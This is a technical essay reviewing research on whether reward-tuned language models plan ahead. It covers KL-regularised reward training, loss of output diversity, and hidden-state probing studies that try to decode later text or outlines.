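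Finished texts can't fully distinguish this explanation from planning. A model computes its hidden states from the text so far, so that text determines any plan they contain. Two models could assign the same probabilities to every continuation even if one represents the advice on sleep several sentences early and the other only at the paragraph break. Experiments on text can rule out the simpler explanations, but telling these two models apart requires examining their hidden states.

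### An experiment to separate the explanations

We can still learn a lot by changing the question, the format or the beginning of an answer. Suppose most answers to the question about stress recommend exercise, sleep, talking to a friend and seeing a doctor, in that order. For each change below, we would collect a hundred answers and compare their exact wording and the order of their points. We would also need human answers to the same questions, to see how much agreement comes from the subject alone.

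| Change | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ask open-ended questions that list no points | The shared outline disappears | The question supplied the points |
| | Only phrases that also occur in answers to other questions remain | Stock phrasing |
| | The same specific points remain, in the same order | Any explanation except that the question lists the points |
| Remove the chat template but keep the same first sentence | The outline disappears | The chat format |
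| | The outline remains | One of the other explanations |
| Begin with an unusual sentence | The later points change to suit it | Early commitment, or a plan formed after the opening |
| | The usual points return | A pull towards likely text, or a plan based on the question |
| Begin with the advice to talk to a friend | The doctor comes next, and exercise and sleep never appear | Early commitment, with each point prompting the next |
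| | Exercise and sleep come next, then the doctor | A record of which points remain, with or without a plan |
| Give a base model the same type of document | Its answers share an outline as often as the RLHF model's | The question or the type of document |
| | Its answers still scatter | An effect of tuning, which could be on phrasing or on planning |

For this to work, the opening sentence has to be unusual, because the model would follow "Stress is a common problem" with its usual answer. If an answer opened with "My grandfather kept bees for forty years" and still gave the usual four recommendations, that would be strong evidence against simple early commitment. An answer that turned into a memoir would be harder to interpret, because the opening might have changed the type of document as well as the points. A second set of openings, unusual in content but clearly part of an advice article,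 would help separate the two effects.

Keeping the first sentence the same when removing the chat template serves a similar purpose. Without that sentence, the model might not answer the question at all, and would then trivially lose the outline. For the base model, we could put the question on a page of reader questions and expert answers and begin the reply. The RLHF model should get the same page, or the two models would again write different kinds of text.

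Several studies have run parts of this experiment. Yun and colleagues removed the chat template, but they didn't keep the opening the same or measure the order of points. Namuduri and colleagues changed the content of prompts and found that structure persisted, which counts against the idea that a question's content fixes the outline. However, their paired prompts had the same form, which may have suggested the structure. Bigelow and colleagues changed single tokens, but only to alternatives that the model gave a fairly high probability, so they didn't test very unusual openings. For base models, the closest test is Fortier and colleagues' work on metaphors, but its texts were too short to have an outline.

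None of these studies moved a later point to the front of a long answer to see which points followed. This would be the most direct test of whether each point simply prompts the next. Researchers could run it on any open model, including the Llama 2 models of the original study, by writing the first sentences of the answer themselves.

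## How reward training can favour a shared outline

A reward model scores finished answers, so training can make an opening sentence more likely if the answers that begin with it tend to end well. Reward training can therefore favour one outline over another even though nobody specifies an outline. This effect follows from the usual training objective, but that doesn't settle whether it amounts to planning.

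### The target of reward training

Let p_base(y) be the probability of a text y before reward training, and let r(y) be its reward. (The starting model has usually been through instruction tuning already, so "base" in these formulas means only the starting point.) Developers look for a new distribution p that maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(y)] − β KL(p ‖ p_base)

The first term is the average reward of texts drawn from p. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y) / p_base(y)) over the same texts. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a larger β means a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

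Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), we can bring the reward inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β E_p[log(p(y) / (p_base(y) exp(r(y)/β)))]

The product p_base(y) exp(r(y)/β) doesn't sum to one over all texts. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

p*(y) = p_base(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of p*, the objective becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

Z doesn't depend on p, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when p = p*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity. So reward training with this penalty is an attempt to match one fixed target distribution.

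The target also determines the probability of each next token. Let D(s) be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish a partial text s. If we add up p* over every text that begins with s and then token x, we get

p*(x | s) = p_base(x | s) × D(s, x) / D(s)

Each token's original probability is multiplied by the average exponentiated reward of the text that follows it, then rescaled. A token that adds no reward itself can become more likely because high-reward text often follows it.

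### A worked example

Suppose an answer can open with A or B, each with probability 0.5. An ending with a reward of 1 follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Any other ending has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5.

The rewarded ending has a weight of exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39, and the other ending has a weight of exp(0) = 1. The averages are then

D(A) = 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 1.64

D(B) = 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 6.75

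The openings were equally likely at the start, so the new probability of B is 6.75 / (1.64 + 6.75), or about 0.80.

Narrower sampling can't produce this change. Lowering the temperature raises each option's probability to a power and rescales the results, which favours options that are already likely, so two openings that each have a probability of 0.5 stay at 0.5. The table treats the ending as a single choice between two options and compares reward training with a temperature of 0.5 at both steps.

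| | Opening B | Rewarded ending after A | Rewarded ending after B | Rewarded ending overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Reward training, β = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The lower temperature makes the endings more predictable but no more successful, because it has no information about which ending earns the reward.

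Rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2 Chat, shifts the answers in the same direction without using this formula. If we draw four answers from the starting model and keep the best, breaking ties at random, the answer we keep begins with B 85% of the time.

### From small preferences to one outline

With a small β, minor differences in reward have enormous effects. For two texts, Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

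p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = (p_base(y₁) / p_base(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

If two outlines are equally likely before training and one scores 0.5 higher, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.5, 148 times as likely at β = 0.1, and about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely at β = 0.01. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that a loss of diversity can be the correct solution to the objective and need not come from a faulty training algorithm.

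*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because p* gives a nonzero probability to every option that had one before. Both results are mathematically correct, but an outline with a probability of one in 10²¹ will almost certainly not appear in a hundred samples.

Gaps large enough to matter in practice also occur in tuned models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, when a prompt called for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls gave the same one. Some gaps between the models' scores exceeded 14 nats, which makes one option over a million times as likely as another. At a temperature of 2, a 14-nat gap would still give odds of about 1,100 to one. The study attributes this to training models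 to follow instructions, so it doesn't show that rewards were responsible.

If two texts earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a good answer that was rare before training therefore stays rare compared with an equally good answer that was common.

If the reward depended only on an answer's points and their order, we would expect answers to share outlines, but the wording within each outline would stay as varied as before. Li and colleagues, however, found anchor spans, which are long passages repeated verbatim across answers. Something else must have narrowed the wording. Instruction tuning may have done this before reward training, or the reward model may have scored certain phrasings higher.

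### Raters' taste for familiar text

A reward model may prefer certain phrasings because its human raters did. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) called this typicality bias. As *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) summarises the idea, people favour familiar text when they compare answers, and the model learns this preference from the data.

We can model the bias by adding a bonus of α log p_base(y) to the reward, on the assumption that text the starting model finds likely is also familiar to raters. The target becomes

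p*(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(y)/β)

This has a similar effect to lowering the sampling temperature, but it applies to whole texts. Suppose a stock phrasing is three times as likely as each of ten alternatives, so its probability is 23%. That probability rises to 47% if α equals β, and to 89% if α is three times β. The same calculation applies to a common order of points, so typicality bias could produce both a shared outline and shared wording without a plan.

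Raters may have good reasons to choose familiar text, though. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and cites evidence that quality falls at both extremes of likelihood. A rater may pick the more predictable of two answers because it is better, and only a comparison of equally good answers can separate a preference for familiarity from a preference for quality.

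The paper's main finding is that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. If training had instilled a general preference for familiar text, we would expect it to affect their judgements too. The finding doesn't rule out typicality bias in the human data, since a model could learn to write familiar text without learning to prefer it.

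*Verbalized Sampling* also proposed a remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The user prompts the model for several answers, with a probability for each, and then draws one from the list. To the extent that this restores variety, the tuned model must still be able to produce the alternatives, even though it rarely does when asked for a single answer.

### Whether the optimum is a plan

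In the worked example, B becomes more likely only because of what comes later. If the reward went to the other ending, A would rise to 0.80 instead. This could be called planning, because the choice of opening serves the ending, as we expect of a writer with a plan.

But the ending influences the opening during training. Afterwards, the network can store the result as a tendency to open with B after this kind of prompt, without representing the ending when it writes the opening. Similarly, a chess player who has memorised an opening can play its moves without thinking about the later positions that make them good. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes turning a model of whole sequences into a next-token model as "compiling system 2 into system 1", meaning that slow deliberation becomes a quick automatic response.

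Even a network that estimated D while writing wouldn't need an outline. D is one number for each candidate token, and measures how well that token's continuations score on average. A model could estimate D well without representing whether the next section is about costs or ethics.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that any scoring of whole texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores, each of which includes the value of all possible continuations. Calculating those scores directly is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁵⁰ continuations of 100 tokens. Blondel and colleagues note that the network has to approximate this value using only the text so far. A stored habit may be good enough for a familiar question, but when the question is unfamiliar, representing the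 likely later points might be the best way to judge an opening. The proof doesn't require the network to do this.

Their result also implies that a dependence on later text doesn't distinguish RLHF models from base models. If a base model fitted its training data perfectly, its next-token probabilities would reflect whole documents too, because the probability of a document's first sentence depends on everything that might follow it. In a base model, each continuation counts according to how often it occurs, and reward training makes its score count as well.

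These theorems are about ideal functions, and the guarantee for real networks weakens with length. Blondel and colleagues show that the divergence from the target is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum length. For T = 500 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 10 nats, which would allow a very poor match. Their experiments confirmed the theory on tiny models, where they could check every possible sequence.

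### The argument from the Bellman equation

Li and colleagues try to explain from first principles why an agent would rely on anchor spans. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state s for an agent that acts as well as possible:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here, a is an action, R is its immediate reward, and P is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

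Li and colleagues consider two extremes. If every action leads to the same random mix of next states, planning is pointless because the agent's choice makes no difference. If the agent can choose its next state freely, it does at least as well as in a random environment with the same connections. They argue that a base model undergoing RLHF is in a situation like the random environment because its initial choices are so random. Returning to text that previously earned a high reward is safer than exploring, and anchor spans help the model avoid states where its next steps are hard to predict.

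Text differs from a random environment because, as Blondel and colleagues observe, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The randomness comes from the model's own choices, which training can change. Li and colleagues claim only that text is similar to a random environment, but the difference matters for their conclusion.

Applying the Bellman equation to the worked example shows this. After either opening, the best action is to write the rewarded ending, so A and B have the same value. The preference for B comes from the KL penalty, which the Bellman equation does not include. The penalty is large for an ending that the starting model rarely writes, so beginning with B leads to a smaller penalty. This suggests a better version of the argument, in which an agent that must stay close to a noisy starting model should avoid openings after which that model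 usually fails.

Training that avoids openings likely to fail can still favour uncertain ones. Suppose opening C always leads to a reward of 0.5, while D leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal. At β = 0.5, the average of exp(r/β) is 2.72 for C and 4.19 for D, so if the two openings start out equally likely, training raises D's probability to 61%. Training favours D because it can also make D's good endings more common. The predictability of the wording doesn't matter either. Training favours an opening with a thousand possible continuations, all rewarded, over one with a single predictable continuation that gets no reward.

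Li and colleagues compare environments and show that more control never hurts an agent, but they don't show that an agent with control should seek out predictable text.

Their argument works better as a description of how training proceeds. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives a similar explanation for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. The model trains on its own outputs, so correct answers that are already more likely get sampled and reinforced more often, which makes them more likely still. An early lead can grow this way until a few answers dominate. This fits the idea that models return to previously rewarded text, but it doesn't require foresight.

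### Whether the trade-off is necessary

The Bellman argument is part of Li and colleagues' case that acting and predicting must compete in any model of fixed capacity. Within a given context, conflict is unavoidable because the model has only one distribution, and p* differs from the starting distribution unless every text earns the same reward. But a model could write as an agent inside a chat template and predict documents faithfully outside it, so the claimed trade-off depends on limited capacity.

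*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) best supports that part of the argument. When each output is simply valid or invalid, the ideal result is the starting model with its invalid outputs removed and the proportions among the valid ones unchanged. In the worked example, B would have a probability of 0.9. A limited network may be unable to represent this ideal. In that case, if β is small, training pushes the network towards distributions that it can represent and that almost always produce valid outputs. The easiest of these contain very few different outputs, because a network that can't reliably separate valid outputs from invalid ones can still score well by repeating a valid one. The paper presents this loss of variety as a qualitative prediction.

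There is also evidence that training narrows models more than the task requires. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR* reports that accuracy on a single attempt largely levelled off after the first few passes through the training data. As the models lost variety, further training mostly reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would be correct.

Changing the objective can preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that are rare under the starting model until the target gives them the same probability as good common ones. By the ratio formula, an equally good answer that is 100 times rarer needs a bonus of β log 100, or about 2.3 at β = 0.5. They report that this improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes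 dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the trained model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

These methods show that an agent can succeed without settling on one answer, but not that it can still predict arbitrary documents, the ability Li and colleagues found to decline. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Its method trains a model on its own continuations, but instead of a reward it uses how closely they match real ones in a space of learned features. The paper reports accuracy equal to RLVR's and better perplexity, so training a model on its own outputs doesn't have to make it worse at prediction.

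Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than writing long answers. Long answers may require more self-predictability, because the model has to stay coherent over hundreds of tokens. The measurements by Li and colleagues show a trade-off in the models they tested, but the argument that every agent must face it is incomplete. Li and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off with a system that switches between an agent model and a world model.

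### Which training stage narrows the output

The theory so far concerns training on rewards, but much of the loss of variety may happen earlier. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same input and across answers to different inputs. We would expect the reduction across inputs if models were reusing stock phrases and templates.

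Later studies differ on which training stage reduces diversity. Karouzos and colleagues list earlier work that attributed the loss of diversity to DPO in stories, to the reward stage in creative tasks and to instruction tuning in reasoning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness benchmark, all the answers sampled after alignment had essentially the same meaning.

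Karouzos and colleagues' own measurements suggest why the results conflict. They tracked the average distance in meaning between answers through the OLMo 3 training stages, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Model | Change from instruction tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
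| Reinforcement learning only | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The first two models went through the same kinds of training with different data. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. DPO reduced the variety of Think's outputs only a little, probably because little variety was left by then.

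The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because developers built Instruct from the instruction-tuned version of Think. Instruct's second round of tuning recovered some of the diversity that the first had removed. The chat template can also distort comparisons between stages. For instance, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used it for the tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B but gave the base version bare prompts.

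The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the task and the reward. On school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level, far more than its average across tasks. Among the models trained only with reinforcement learning, one rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

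The OLMo 3 reinforcement learning stages had no KL penalty. In the formula for p*, this corresponds to β approaching zero, where small differences in reward should matter most. Yet the models trained only this way kept most of their diversity. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, and rewards that score all correct answers equally do not favour any one of them. The target distribution shows which way rewards push a model, but it is a poor guide to how far real training moves it.

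If instruction tuning causes most of the narrowing, reward training can't be the direct cause of most of it, because instruction tuning only imitates examples. Reward training could still contribute indirectly. Some of the examples used to train Instruct came from GPT-4, which had been through RLHF, so Instruct could have copied outlines that reward training favoured in GPT-4.

The newer results may also underestimate the role of rewards in Llama 2 Chat. Meta collected far more human comparisons than instruction examples for that model, so reward training could account for a larger share of its outlines than it would in OLMo 3.

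### Teacher forcing and the pressure to plan

The training stages also differ in whose text the model continues. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) uses "teacher forcing" to mean next-token training on real text, the practice behind exposure bias. Instruction tuning normally also uses teacher forcing, whereas PPO trains the model on its own answers.

Hanna and Ameisen draw on work by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) to suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan. Suppose the training text reads "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", and a model that doesn't plan gives "an" a probability of only 10%. Its loss at that one token is about 2.3, but the training text then supplies "an", and the model can predict "accountant" without difficulty. When the same model generates its own text, it will usually write "a" and then have to either make a grammatical error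 or choose a different noun. A reward that depends on the result penalises the model for that poor start.

The same reasoning applies to outlines. The introduction to an article about gene editing may announce a section on ethics before the model has to predict that section. The model can therefore learn to follow outlines that other writers reveal without learning to prepare its own. Teacher forcing still encourages some planning, because a model that anticipates the rest of the article can predict the introduction more easily.

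Blondel and colleagues regard their proof as a reply to the criticism that next-token training is short-sighted. But the proof concerns the best possible result of training and doesn't establish whether real training reaches it. They suggest that models fail to plan because that result is hard to reach. A model that is capable of lookahead in principle can still learn easier shortcuts first.

Training on its own outputs encourages a model to avoid bad outcomes, which it can do without planning. The model could learn to always write "an" after this sentence, or switch to a phrase such as "a financial professional". In a long answer, it could keep to a familiar sequence of points that rarely goes wrong, and a hundred samples would then share an outline. Hanna and Ameisen also think that planning is hard to learn, and that models may learn it only after simpler ways to reduce their loss are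 exhausted. They suggest the effect of reinforcement learning as a possibility but did not test it.

The argument also does not apply equally to every model that Li and colleagues call an RLHF model. In its usual form, DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and the model predicts each token from the existing text before it. The preference-trained Tulu 2 and OLMo models were trained this way, so they never had to continue from their own mistakes during that stage. Llama 2 Chat did so, at least in the rounds that used PPO.

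## Whether hidden states carry later content in advance

If an RLHF model follows an outline, its hidden states should contain information about later points before it writes them. Researchers have used probes to look for this information from one token to a whole document ahead, and they usually find some. This is good evidence of a plan only if the probe predicts later content better than a reader could from the text so far.

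### The probe in the blueprint study

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and its RLHF version. A linear probe scores each candidate token by a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so it can only detect information that the model stores in a fairly direct form. The team used 100,000 tokens each from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and Anthropic's Helpful data, which resembles what an assistant writes.

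The probe's task was to predict the token one, two or three places after the model's next token. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next token is "New", so the probe's nearest target would be "York".

Hidden states from the RLHF model predicted its own text more accurately than the base model's states predicted base text. When the team used each model's states to predict the other model's text, the base model's states were more accurate. They suggest that the RLHF model may contain a subset of the information in the base model.

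Both results could arise simply because RLHF text is easier to predict. In this invented example, the two models' states are equally informative:

| Invented probe accuracy | Predicting RLHF text | Predicting base text |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF states | 40% | 25% |
| Base states | 40% | 25% |

The RLHF model still does better on its own text, by 40% to 25%, and the base model does better on the cross-test by the same margin. To show that RLHF states carry more information about later text, we would have to compare both models' states on the same text. The paper graphs all four combinations but doesn't discuss this comparison.

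The cross-test is also a control. The base model didn't write the RLHF text, so its states can't contain a plan for it. Whatever they predict about that text must come from general knowledge of how such texts continue, or from habits the two models share.

Random sampling is another reason for the RLHF model's advantage, because a hidden state can't contain the result of a draw that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the probe is right only when every token up to its target is the model's most likely choice. For the furthest target, that means four tokens in a row. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, roughly the RLHF models' average on their own text, this happens 66% of the time. At 0.7, more than the base models' average, it happens 24% of the time. A base model with a perfect plan for its most likely continuation would therefore score badly on this test.

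The range is also too short for an outline, because a probe that predicts four tokens ahead would usually not reach the end of one anchor span.

### Where the method came from

The blueprint study took its method from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-J-6B, a base model. Besides using linear probes, the researchers moved a hidden state into an unrelated text. They would save the state at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", insert it at the end of a phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. If the model then wrote "New York City", the inserted state must have carried that information.

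Their best method replaced the unrelated phrase with ten vectors trained to help the model express the information in the hidden state. At some layers, it predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy. A baseline that used only counts of neighbouring token pairs reached 20.1% for the token just after the next one.

This accuracy comes only partly from the hidden state. When the method predicts "York", it also gives GPT-J the word "New" as ordinary text, and there is little need for a plan to predict "York" from "New". A stricter baseline would use the same model, trained vectors and the word "New", but leave out the inserted state.

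Accuracy also rose steeply with the model's confidence in its next token:

| GPT-J's confidence in its next token | Accuracy one token further on |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

When RLHF models write, they are in the table's highest group much more often than base models are, which is a good reason to expect better probe results from them even if they plan no more than base models do. The table doesn't predict the size of the difference between the Llama models, because it comes from a different model and a stronger method than the linear probe. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favoured predictable text.

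The trained vectors worked best at layer 14 of GPT-J's 28 and outperformed the linear probes. A linear probe near the top of the network, like the one in the blueprint study, may therefore miss information in both models.

### Two reasons a state can predict later text

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs to predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

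A model can learn pre-caching because later positions can attend to earlier hidden states. In ordinary training, an error at a later token therefore changes the computations at earlier positions. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wu, Morris and Levine tested the two explanations with myopic training, which removes the influence of later errors so that each position learns only to predict its own next token. If hidden states still carry information about later tokens after such training, the model did not need pressure to look ahead to develop it.

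The Madison Square Garden example is a plausible case of breadcrumbs. The model probably has to represent New York to choose "New", and this representation also predicts "York". The same could happen over a longer distance in an answer about stress. The model needs to represent the subject to write its first sentence, and a probe could use that representation to predict that the answer will mention sleep.

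Breadcrumbs don't rule out planning, though. In Hanna and Ameisen's example of a person who handles financial records, a representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an" as its next token. This is planning by their definition, but it isn't strictly pre-caching, because the representation helps the model with the token it is currently predicting. Pre-caching alone doesn't meet their definition, because the stored information might not affect which later word the model writes.

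### Reading features of an answer from its prompt

Dong and colleagues looked much further ahead than a few tokens. They tested whether hidden states at the end of a prompt could predict six features of the answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal appears in a story continuation
- which option the model chooses after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question is correct
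- whether its verdict on a factual claim is correct

They tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The models always chose the most likely token, which avoids the problem of random draws because each prompt has only one possible answer.

The probes predicted all six features to some degree. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. For the other features, the probes beat random guessing on both kinds of model. They also worked, though less accurately, on a second dataset for the same task. For instance, a probe trained on school mathematics problems could predict the number of steps in solutions to harder problems.

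Random guessing is a weak baseline for most of these features, because a probe can beat it using properties of the question, with no information about the words of the answer. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. Hard problems usually take more steps in any dataset, and whether a model answers correctly depends largely on how hard the question is. A fairer baseline would be a separate model trained to predict the same features from the prompt alone.

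Predicting which option the model will choose after its explanation gives better evidence that hidden states carry later content. One example asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and the options include "populated areas". The model can probably find the answer while reading the question, before it writes any reasoning. Its hidden states would then carry information about later text, but only about a single choice, like representing Austin before writing "The capital of Texas is Austin".

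In the story task, the model gets a story's first sentence and adds one sentence that introduces a new animal. The animal usually appears within a few words, so the task covers only a short distance. The first sentence may also hint at the animal, since a walk in the park suggests different animals from a day at sea.

Another problem is that the team got extra training and test examples by cutting answers off shortly before the key information and using the hidden state at that point. For these examples, the probe could draw on words the model had already written, so its scores don't measure only what was in the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

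This may also affect a result that the team interprets as three phases of planning. When they applied the probes at evenly spaced points in an answer, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest the model begins with an overview, then writes locally, then becomes clearer about its goal. But the extra training examples for the story task came from shortly before the animal's name, so accuracy may have fallen in the middle because the probes had fewer training examples from there. The rise at the end could also come from the growing amount of visible text.

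Within each family of tuned models, probes did better on larger models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. This may be because larger models plan more, or because they represent the prompt better. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did much better than either. So a model can have useful information about its answer without being able to state it, and asking a model about its outline would be a poor substitute for a probe.

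None of the six features is an outline, because an answer's length and number of steps can be predictable before the order of its points is settled. Dong and colleagues also leave the causal question to future work.

### Decoding paragraphs

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to turn hidden states directly into text. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a tuned model, and focused on the blank line between paragraphs, which the model processes as a separate token. The model computes that token's hidden states at all layers just before it chooses the first word of the new paragraph.

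The first method needs no training. It inserts these states into a copy of the model that has no other context and has it generate text. The second trains a linear map from the hidden states to an embedding of the next paragraph. The embedding comes from SONAR, a system that can also turn embeddings back into text.

The team compared the results with the paragraph the model really wrote. As a lower limit, they let the model write from an empty context. As an upper limit, they gave it the full preceding text again and had it write a new version of the paragraph. GPT-4o-mini judged how well subjects and details matched:

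| How the text was produced | Average similarity in meaning | Related subject or closer | At least moderately specific shared details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 | 4% | not stated |
| States moved to an empty copy | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map to an embedding | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full context, written again | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

They also gave the model only the first few tokens of the real paragraph. With five tokens, the similarity was 0.50, about the same as for the two methods. They therefore claim that the hidden states contain at least five tokens' worth of information about future text.

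The states reveal about as much about the paragraph as its first five tokens would, which doesn't mean that they contain those tokens. The comparison depends on what we measure. The linear map did better on subject than ten tokens, which produced a related subject 51% of the time. Five tokens did better than either method on moderately specific details, scoring 17%.

In one published example, from an article about migraines, the real paragraph says that understanding your triggers is the first step towards managing your symptoms. The linear map produced a repetitive paragraph about understanding and managing migraines, while the empty copy wrote about sleep. In another example, the real paragraph introduces a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear map produced a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019. The empty copy recovered the type of paragraph but not its subject, writing about "the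 [Year] conference, held on [Date] at [Location]" with blanks for the field and the speakers too.

An outline consists largely of decisions about paragraph type, such as where to put the introduction and conclusion. But a single example can't show how often the hidden states contain this information.

The bigger problem is again the baseline. A paragraph in an article about migraines will nearly always be about migraines, so a state that contains only the article's subject will easily beat an empty context. The prompts also gave a title and a list of topics to cover. To test whether a state contains information specific to the next paragraph, we could decode states from other paragraph breaks in the same article and check whether they match that paragraph equally well.

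### When the next topic appears

An experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues comes closer to testing for specific content. They used Gemma 2 9B with pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They then transferred the hidden state from each token near the paragraph break into a copy of the model that had not been given the paragraphs, and compared the text it produced with the second paragraph.

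Over 20 pairs, the average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. So the next topic became prominent only when the model reached the break. The team calls the model "relatively myopic", meaning it mostly represents the paragraph it is writing.

This fits the explanation that a model computes its next point at the paragraph break and doesn't need to store it earlier. In a follow-up, the team replaced other tokens near the transition with a paragraph break. Doing so five tokens before the real transition gave a similarity of 0.45, far above the usual value before a break. The break itself seems to help bring up the next topic, although the effect varied a lot and appeared only in some cases.

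The method may miss a plan that the model isn't using yet. In the middle of a sentence about blockchain, the strongest information in the hidden state will concern the rest of that sentence, so the empty copy will probably continue that sentence. A weaker trace of a later topic, such as Mayan architecture, could be present without affecting the result. A trained probe would be a better test for it.

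### Decoding a whole outline

For whole documents, the team used the hidden states at the line break after the prompt, before the answer began. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised each finished answer in four or five bullet points, and the team trained a linear map to predict the summary's SONAR embedding from those hidden states. GPT-4o-mini then compared the outline decoded from the predicted embedding with the original summary.

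The decoded outline's subject matched the real one at least moderately in 54% of cases. Only 24% of decoded outlines reached even the lowest level of shared detail, which could mean sharing a single concept. One real outline went from rising college costs to types of student loans, the consequences of debt, responsible borrowing and financial success. The decoded version began with "1st Grade School Expenditure" and "Increased Financial Liabilities", then kept repeating "Increased Expenditure". An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, became one about "small-scale dinosaurs".

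Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a model of this size either doesn't plan at the scale of an outline or doesn't store the plan in a form that a linear map can decode. They think their result on paragraph breaks favours the first explanation.

The decoder could also cause some of the failure. SONAR represents sentences, so it may not reproduce a numbered list of short phrases well. For paragraphs, the team checked this by encoding the real text and decoding it again, which gave a similarity of 0.94. The same check on the real outlines would show how much of the failure comes from SONAR. For outlines, the team instead reports a comparison with a summary that another model wrote after reading the full answer, which doesn't test the decoder.

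It would also help to know whether Llama 3.2 3B Instruct produces a shared outline at all. If a hundred of its answers to one question made the same points in the same order, and only the subject could be decoded from the hidden states, that would be evidence that a shared outline doesn't require a plan at the start. If its answers had no shared outline, the failed decoding would be little evidence about the models in the blueprint study.

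### Swapping the animal

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They took 1,000 first sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and asked each model to continue with one sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt. This avoids one of the problems with the original experiment, because the probe used no states from partway through the answer.

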